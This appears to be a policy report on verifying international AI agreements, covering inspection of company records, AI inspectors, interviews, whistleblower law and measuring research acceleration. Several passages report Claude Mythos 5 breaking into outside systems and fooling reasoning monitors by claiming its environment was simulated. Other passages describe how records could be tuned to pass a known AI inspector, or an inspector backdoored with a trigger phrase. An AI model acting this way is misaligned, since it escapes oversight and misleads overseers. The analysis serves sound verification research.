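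The convention also gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and then up to 108 hours to let them into the site. A chemical plant could remove a lot of evidence in that time. An AI company that had already sent signed roots couldn't rewrite its logs without the verifier noticing. It could delete entries, but it couldn't then produce them when asked.

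No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The rules have been tried in many exercises, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state with something to hide.

### Four ways for people to inspect the records

The simplest arrangement is for inspectors to visit the company, choose records and read them on its computers, with the company checking their notes before they leave. This would work for approval records and release notes, which are short and fairly few. It is poorly suited to transcripts of agents developing new training methods, because an inspector who has understood a method can remember it without notes.

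Embedded auditors stay at the site for months or years. Under a 1987 treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). The inspectors at Votkinsk could do most of their job from the gate because a missile is too big to hide on a person. An auditor of AI research would have to work inside, where she would learn what normal activity looks like but also a great deal about the company's plans.

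Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track metrics such as the share of research that Claude leads. This would be a useful trial of embedded inspection, although Anthropic is choosing the evaluators, which it couldn't do with a rival state's inspectors.

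In a sealed room, inspectors can read freely but can send out only an agreed amount of information. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe outputs ranging from a single yes or no to unlimited detail. At the strict end, volunteer inspectors could be physically isolated so that they couldn't pass on what they had read. They might have to stay isolated until the secrets were out of date, which would put off most volunteers.

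Agreed queries let inspectors check the records without seeing them. Both sides inspect a small program, run it on the company's private data and see only the result. A query might count the sessions in which an agent changed the training code without a person's approval. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of exchange. It adds that a program, unlike a human inspector, can be inspected down to the last byte.

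Queries reveal only what their writers thought to ask about, and the results depend on how the company labeled its records. If the company recorded AI agents' work under engineers' names, a count of the agents' work would be too low. Enough queries can also reveal secrets. An inspector who could ask how many experiments used one technique, and then another, would gradually learn which techniques the company is pursuing. The parties would have to agree on a list of questions and limit how often each side could ask them.

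The program also has to run somewhere that both sides trust. Running it in a chip's protected area would again require trusting the manufacturer, and that area can leak data through physical signals, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest that states build a data centre together, inspect all its equipment and use it for these private computations. They think a serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable within a few years.

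### AI inspectors

Software can read far more records than people can. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them all. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

An AI inspector would do similar work for a rival state. The parties would put a model on a sealed machine at the company's site and give it the logs, the code and the treaty's rules. The model could follow a suspicious change from one record to another, as a human inspector would. It would then report a verdict of compliant, not compliant or unclear, and the parties would erase the machine.

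Baker and colleagues explain that an AI auditor, like a human one, can adapt to tricks that the writers of a fixed test didn't anticipate. The parties can also wipe its memory, whereas a human auditor can't forget what they have read. In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough, and Scher and Thiergart likewise said the idea depended on favourable developments in AI. Anthropic's search suggests that capability is now a much smaller obstacle, but reliability against a government that wants to deceive the inspector remains uncertain.

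Text in the records could mislead an AI inspector. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the break-ins. They missed the one by Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted its written claim that the environment was simulated. A company trying to cheat could fill its transcripts with such claims. The parties could reduce this risk by running a second inspector that sees only the agents' actions. In tests, Anthropic's live monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught the break-in behaviour.

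A more serious difficulty is that a company that knows which model will inspect it can run a copy in private and adjust its records until they pass. The verifier would never see the failed attempts. The best defence is to keep the inspecting model secret. The company can tolerate this if only one of three verdicts leaves the room, because each verdict carries less than two bits of information. Even a thousand inspections would release only about 200 bytes. Fingerprinting the logs in advance is just as important, because the company can't adjust records after committing to them.

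The inspected state might then fear that the secret model will report a breach whatever it finds. It could bring its own model to examine the same records, and a third country could bring another. If the models' results differed, people from both sides would examine the disputed records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly argues that when a check on computing equipment fails, the parties need a procedure, agreed beforehand, that reveals a little more at each step until they can tell a technical fault from cheating.

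Inspecting the model itself wouldn't be enough to show that it reports violations reliably. Lawfare's argument about checking code to the last byte applies to a short query program, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody can read in that way. Someone could train a model to overlook any session that contains a particular phrase, and the phrase would be very hard to find. Testing with planted violations would catch an unreliable or weak model but probably not one with a well-hidden trigger, so the parties should use models from several countries.

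False alarms would also be common. An AI inspector that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms in a week of 100 million transcripts. A second, more careful model could remove most of these, but it might also dismiss some real violations.

All of this is still at the design stage. The Institute for Progress wants the US government and industry to set up test sites for verification equipment, run prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre. These projects would be good opportunities to test whether one team's AI inspector could find violations hidden in another team's records.

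### The fear of espionage

In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with inspections. According to War on the Rocks, instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and an on-site inspection that settled the question was also an opportunity to spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

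AI research may be even more sensitive than missile production, because a new training method may fit into a few sentences that an inspector could remember. Limiting how much data leaves a sealed room protects a model's weights well, since they can fill a terabyte, but it protects ideas poorly. Plan A would have companies publish their methods, which would leave much less to steal. Under most other proposals, a company would have good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its transcripts and instead let them run queries or use AI inspectors.

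Judging by past arms control agreements, an agreement between the United States and China would probably rely on American and Chinese inspectors, the arrangement companies would fear most. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 such agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. Agreements among many states used outside bodies much more often.

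Baker and colleagues think an inspected state would more easily trust a third party, but a third party would take longer to set up and wouldn't have the support of a major power's intelligence services. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. This arrangement could also work for reading records.

Outside reviewers also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models through its account. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. An inspectorate with transcripts from every leading AI company would attract much more determined attackers.

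### What outside reviewers have seen so far

METR's work with Anthropic is the most developed example of outside access to an AI company's internal records. In 2025, METR mostly read a report. Anthropic showed it all the text removed from the public version of the company's first risk report and asked whether the removals were appropriate (Anthropic 2025). For the February 2026 report, METR also saw an internal review, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey on the use of models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

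Reviewers' access for the August 2026 report depended on the subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. For the section on automated research, METR received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could again remove confidential information, but this time METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on what was missing.

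This access was enough for METR to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A domestic regulator could learn a lot from such a review, but a rival government would have to take METR's word for the evidence Anthropic had removed. METR could also see only what Anthropic gave it.

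The agreement on the four break-ins goes further. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which gives it some chance of finding things Anthropic missed. METR has eight weeks to investigate, which the two organisations can extend. Anthropic's employees may also tell METR confidential information, so the investigators can ask about things nobody wrote down.

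## Interviews, whistleblowers and reports from the public

People can tell inspectors things that nobody wrote down and that inspectors would be unlikely to learn from logs or power meters. Suppose a transcript shows an engineer asking an AI agent for faster chip code to cut the cost of serving customers. She may really have wanted the code for the next training run. Her manager may have told the team, in a meeting without notes, to record research agents' work as customer use. She may also have noticed that six colleagues have moved to a project they won't discuss.

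Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people. Whistleblower programmes give employees a way to report violations. Interviews may lead employees to reveal a violation by accident, because people who have agreed on a false story struggle to keep the details consistent. Intelligence services can also recruit sources and intercept messages without the other state's cooperation. All three rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. Developers credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

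These programmes need no new equipment, so states could start them quickly. It is unclear how effective they would be against a government that gave the forbidden work to a few loyal people and watched them closely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares 28 ways to check a ban on AI research and still concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the best ways to find a secret project.

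### What insiders have revealed in the past

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, later argued for "societal verification" of a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. National laws would give every citizen the right and duty to report a violation to an international authority. Rotblat expected scientists and engineers to be especially valuable informants because they would recognise forbidden work. No major arms control treaty has created such a duty, so nobody knows how many citizens would fulfil it.

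Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, secretly photographed the plant and took the pictures to the Sunday Times in London. Experts who studied his evidence concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and kidnapped him days before the newspaper published the story in October 1986. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

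Vanunu's evidence was detailed enough for experts to check, but it led to no inspection because Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the treaty or the IAEA's safeguards protects an informant from his own government, so Israel's membership would not have helped Vanunu himself.

In Iraq, insiders exposed work that other methods had missed. In 1991 a defector revealed that the country was enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method so old-fashioned that foreign intelligence agencies had hardly considered it. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. It also led UN inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found more than half a million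 pages of documents. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had since destroyed its banned weapons. He went home in February 1996, and members of his clan killed him within days.

Fear made other interviews hard to interpret. Iraqi officials known as "minders" sat in on many of them, and scientists had good reason to think a wrong answer would endanger their families. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question people without minders and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, reported on 7 March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that only 10 had accepted its terms. The invasion began less than two weeks later, before the team had interviewed anyone abroad.

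American investigators found after the war that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, so many of the scientists who denied having any had told the truth. In *State of War* (2006), the journalist James Risen reported that the CIA had sent about 30 relatives of Iraqi scientists to ask them about the weapons programmes. All the relatives reported that the programmes had ended, but the agency didn't believe it. American officials did believe an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile germ laboratories and later admitted that he had made them up.

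Inspectors would learn more by asking about details they can check than by asking whether a secret programme exists, because a truthful scientist and a well-rehearsed liar may give the same denial.

### How often insiders come forward

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a random sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87 per cent acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. The sample includes only people who spoke up and became known for it, so it can't show how many others knew and kept quiet.

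At least two-thirds of these people made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Even a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if automation had sped up AI research.

Money played a role in 27 per cent of the cases, although rewards were rarely available. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays 10 to 30 per cent and, according to Scher, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty violation might not lead to a fine, so the parties would need another source of money. They might also object to rewards, which Scher and colleagues warn could look like paying people to betray their own countries. Baker and colleagues would limit rewards to claims that someone can confirm independently, which would discourage fabrications like Curveball's.

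### How an interview programme would run

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. They would also place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations. In another version of the text, *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website, an international agency would do both.

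The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which is understandable but would put a minder back in the room. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same weakness, because inspectors may question a site's staff only when the inspected state's representatives are present.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state regularly send employees to meet inspectors privately near their office, in a building the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a long conversation wouldn't expose an informant. Meeting in person would be safer than using a website for anonymous tips, because a government can film an employee's screen or tamper with her computer. To reassure the inspected state, the parties would agree on which questions inspectors may ask, and employees could tell their company if an inspector pressed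 them for trade secrets.

Inspectors should choose most of the interviewees themselves. A random draw from the staff list would make it harder for a company to send only people it had coached. Inspectors could also add anyone named in a suspicious record. To find a hidden site, they would need to talk to people outside the research teams as well. Baker and colleagues suggest maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers and finance staff. If the company left people off the staff list, inspectors might find them through their publications or social media, or notice that a team was oddly small for its job.

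Witnesses' families need protection too. The draft agreement would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers' relatives and close associates, offer families asylum and arrange their travel. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents: a 1949 law that let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. But each side could use asylum to recruit the other's best researchers, who would bring their methods with them. Sending families to a third country would make such recruitment less tempting.

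Interviewers could use the procedure that Bodkin and colleagues propose for comprehension audits. The people responsible for a piece of work get short notice, so they have little time to rehearse, and the meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The auditor asks open questions, repeats the answers back to confirm them and follows up on anything vague. The table adapts this procedure to a treaty, using invented examples.

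| Question | Where inspectors could check the answer | A mismatch that would need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| What did you ask your agents to do last month, and why? | Transcripts; the code that resulted | She describes customer service work, but the code went into a training run |
| Why did you approve this experiment? | The approval record; the results available that day | She can't say what the experiment tested |
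| Who first suggested this line of research? | Meeting notes; the earliest written proposal | She names a colleague, but an agent wrote the first proposal |
| Has anyone asked you to label work differently or keep it out of the logs? | The declared chip-hours; colleagues' answers | She says no, but two colleagues separately describe the same instruction |
| Which of your colleagues changed projects this year? | Staff lists; payroll; door passes | Several people have left the staff list but still draw a salary |

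An employee can also check her company's declaration without inspectors seeing it. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the company puts its claims on a computer, and representatives of both sides supervise the room without seeing the screen. The employee reads the entries about her own work and can report any that are false. The verifier takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file to confirm that the company hasn't made different claims elsewhere.

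Lie detectors would add little. In 2003 the US National Research Council estimated that if 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, a polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Scher thinks even weak signals could prompt further investigation, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

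Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation is not doing forbidden research. This would be cheap, and it would force a cheating company to involve more people in the lie or hide the research from more of its staff. Scher expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

### Which reports the law protects

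In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case and explains that the law offered him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the AI risks that worry insiders are legal.

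Newer laws and proposals go further, but they differ in whom they protect and which reports they cover.

| Place | Who has protection | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53, in force) | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage; violations of the act | State and federal authorities; certain people in the company |
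| United States (AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed) | AI workers | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security; violations of the law | Federal authorities; Congress; managers |
| European Union (in force) | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | National authorities; the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases |
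| China | No special protection for AI workers | Some safety hazards and illegal business practices, under general rules | Chinese authorities |

Late amendments to California's AI whistleblower protections reduced the number of people they cover and weakened their safeguards, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who runs research agents but has no safety role would probably not be covered, though the state's general whistleblower law might give her some protection.

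The federal proposal would suit AI research much better, because employees could report a danger without having to identify a broken law. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and that version also covers contractors. In October the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, was still campaigning for Congress to pass the original bill.

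Workers can already report some concerns anonymously. The EU's AI Office opened a secure channel in November 2025. New York's attorney general invited AI workers to use a similar portal in September 2026, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Both channels send reports to authorities in the jurisdiction that regulates the company, and those authorities may have no interest in telling a rival state what they learn.

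### Could an employee lawfully tell a foreign inspector?

No major AI power clearly protects an employee who takes confidential technical information to another country's inspectors. In the United States, a person who reports a suspected crime to American officials in confidence is immune from prosecution for revealing a trade secret. That immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials, and passing trade secrets to a foreign government can lead to 15 years in prison. Scher and colleagues also point to export rules that treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as exporting it, even within the United States.

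European law protects whistleblowers who report to European authorities or, under strict conditions, disclose information to the public, but it doesn't override member states' rules on classified information. In China, giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can be punished with life in prison or, in the gravest cases, death. Chinese law defines state secrets so broadly that an employee couldn't safely assume information about advanced AI research was exempt.

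An employee could still pass on facts that are neither secret nor export-controlled, but those would rarely be enough to prove a violation. The draft agreement would cancel contract terms that forbid a protected report. Each state would also have to add exceptions to its laws on espionage, trade secrets and exports, and employees would have to believe that courts would honour those exceptions.

Interviews are legally simpler than whistleblowing because the inspected state has agreed to them. Its government can authorise employees to answer a published list of questions. This is a good reason to begin with interviews, even though whistleblowers might reveal more.

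### Reports from the public

People with no inside knowledge can also help with verification. Krawec describes how the IAEA's software collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check. She proposes a public database of the same kind for AI, which independent researchers could build without permission from any state or company. It could include job advertisements, shipping records and staff members' public statements.

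Such material would mostly help inspectors decide whom to interview. In September 2026, a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, with a warning about existential risk, went viral (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A resignation like this shows that someone inside is worried, but not what the company's agents were doing. A public database would also reveal more about American companies than Chinese ones, because the Chinese government can censor posts and punish the people who write them.

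### Fewer people who know

Automating AI research reduces the number of people who could witness a violation. Suppose everyone who knows about a violation has the same small, independent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report then rises with the number of people who know. The table's values for each person's chance of reporting are illustrative.

| People who know | Chance of a report if each person's chance is 1 per cent | Chance of a report if each person's chance is 0.1 per cent |
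|---|---|---|
| 287, as many as OpenAI credited on GPT-4 | 94% | 25% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |

The chance that someone reports a secret project could fall even further, because a government that needs only five people can pick the five it trusts most. Scher warns that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, a secret project will need computing power but no human experts.

The people who remain may also know less. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says there are days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that he barely looks at raw code. These are individual remarks, but there is also experimental evidence. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI, and those who used AI understood it less well.

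Bodkin and colleagues' study of open-source AI projects found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes in which the researchers detected no AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the rate had fallen below 30 per cent. Part of that drop reflects a changing mix of projects, and some bulk accounts may run simple scripts instead of AI agents. Still, if reviewers at AI companies behave similarly, an employee could sincerely deny a violation by her own AI agents.

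Inspectors can test a company's claim that people direct its research by asking the team why an experiment took place. If nobody can explain, that casts doubt on the claim. By Bodkin and colleagues' figures, if people fail to understand a quarter of the company's projects, auditing 17 randomly chosen projects would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such failure. If the share is only 5 per cent, it would take 90 audits. A failure could have an innocent cause, such as the departure of the one person who understood the work. Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company.

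A treaty could also require named people to approve important decisions, so that inspectors would still have witnesses to question. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. A cheating company could remove that training, but the people who did so would know about the violation. Inspectors would also need to check an agent's report against other records, because models can misdescribe what they are doing, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it broke into outside systems.

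None of these measures would reach a team that the state had kept off every list. The only other witnesses might be the people who deliver the team's chips and repair its cooling system. An electrician could tell inspectors that the building exists and how much power it uses, but probably not what the AI agents there are working on.

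## Inferring automation from the pace of progress

Even if nobody will talk about a company's research agents, a rival can test the models the company sells. If those models start improving much faster, agents may be doing more of the research. This method needs no inspectors, because anyone can buy access to a released model. But progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation, as it did in 2024.

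### Separating better methods from more computing power

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computation and partly because researchers find better methods. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less computation. To measure it, an outsider finds two models of different dates that do equally well on the same tests and compares the computation used to train them:

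improvement in methods = (older model's training FLOP) ÷ (newer model's training FLOP).

Suppose a 2025 model needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a 2026 model reached it with 4 × 10²⁴. Methods improved 2.5-fold in that year. Effective compute combines this gain with the growth in computation:

effective compute = training FLOP × improvement in methods since a reference date.

If the same company's best 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model's effective compute is 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 terms. The company would have needed that much computation to build an equally good model with 2025 methods.

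Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given result halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The 22,000-fold gain over ten years mentioned earlier is about 2.7-fold a year, but the 20-fold gain for very small models is only 1.35-fold a year. If training computation also grows three- to fourfold a year, effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year on the central estimate, with a range of about 5-fold to 21-fold.

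Outsiders often have to guess how much computation a company used. They also estimate the improvement in methods as whatever progress computation doesn't explain, so the estimate includes better training data and anything the company copied from a competitor, as well as ideas from its own staff or agents.

### How long an acceleration could go unnoticed

Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and automation raises that to a hundredfold. After *t* years, the company is ahead of its old trend by a factor of

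100ᵗ ÷ 10ᵗ = 10ᵗ.

An outside estimate of a company's effective compute could plausibly be wrong by a factor of three. Actual compute would exceed the expected level by that factor only after 0.48 years, so a rival would wait nearly six months before it could rule out a measurement error. By then the company's effective compute would have grown ninefold instead of threefold.

Going from a tenfold gain a year to a hundredfold gain doubles the pace of progress, because a hundredfold gain is two tenfold gains in a row. The table shows the delay for other changes of pace and the effect of a company keeping each model to itself for three months before release.

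| Pace compared with normal | Growth in effective compute per year | Months until the gap reaches a factor of three | Months if outsiders see each model three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 20-fold | 19 | 22 |
| 1.5 times | 32-fold | 11 | 14 |
| 2 times | 100-fold | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 3 times | 1,000-fold | 2.9 | 5.9 |

The delay could be shorter if the errors are consistent. For example, if the estimate for every model is three times too high, the trend is still right. But companies release only a few major models a year, so a rival would have very few points from which to estimate the trend.

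### Progress doubled in 2024 without research agents

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one scale, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, also sped up that year, by 40 per cent.

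The 2024 acceleration in AI progress coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Agents at the time were too weak to do much research, so a verifier who treated a doubling of pace as proof of automation would have raised a false alarm.

The result also depends on the test. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined showed an acceleration, but the fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

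### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the effect of automation from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

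METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In the table above, 1.3 times corresponds to a delay of 19 months, and 3 times to a delay of 3 months.

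METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was causing perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. The material Anthropic redacted included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. METR saw this material but found that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

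METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve a quarter of a company's computing power for safety would need the same kind of check, and an inspected state could not be allowed to cancel it.

The assessment also shows how hard it would be to enforce a limit on pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a treaty set its limit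 at two, an inspected state could cite 1.97 as evidence of compliance, while its rival could cite a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 to argue the opposite.

### What the public models would have shown

A foreign government could have tested only the released models, so it would have had weaker evidence than METR that progress was accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the results from those models are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. Results from the unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

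dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research, but kept the details secret.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another forum post, proposes that the acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than research agents. The acceleration in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, and Anthropic may have benefited from reinforcement learning later. This explanation fits the public data well. METR saw internal figures on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but the public has only METR's word for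 that.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model sees the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2, the loss for that word is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The average over a long text is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity.

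OpenAI released the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The geometric mean of the probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 2 per cent a year at the old rate and 17 per cent at the new one.

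In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that human research could explain the whole change, although the timing suggests that agents had begun to improve pretraining. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use computing power that it had previously been unable to use well. The forum post doesn't prove this account, but a verifier would have to rule it out before attributing the change to automation.

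Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from better methods.

The measurements may be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code was small.

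Loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Since early 2026, loss has instead broken from its trend while the ECI and a METR index called MCI have not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised in a note of 5 December that loss and capability measures diverge because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

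### What employees say about their own productivity

Staff estimates could in principle show what caused faster progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), inferred that AI had probably more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Kwa noted that this could be wrong, for example if AI writes twice as much code to do the same job, or mainly speeds up low-value code that nobody would have written before.

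Surveys are even weaker evidence. When Anthropic reported that staff felt four times as productive with Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

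Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of progress instead. In the earlier example, her reasoning would start from normal growth of tenfold a year, which comes from a 3.5-fold increase in computation and a 2.9-fold improvement in methods. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, hundredfold growth a year requires methods to improve about 29-fold a year. That is 3.2 times the normal pace, since 2.9 to the power of 3.2 is about 29.

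If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and computing stays the same, making progress 3.2 times faster takes about ten times as much labour (3.2 squared). Cotra starts from a speedup of two to three times, which implies four to nine times as much labour, then raises her estimate to around ten because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

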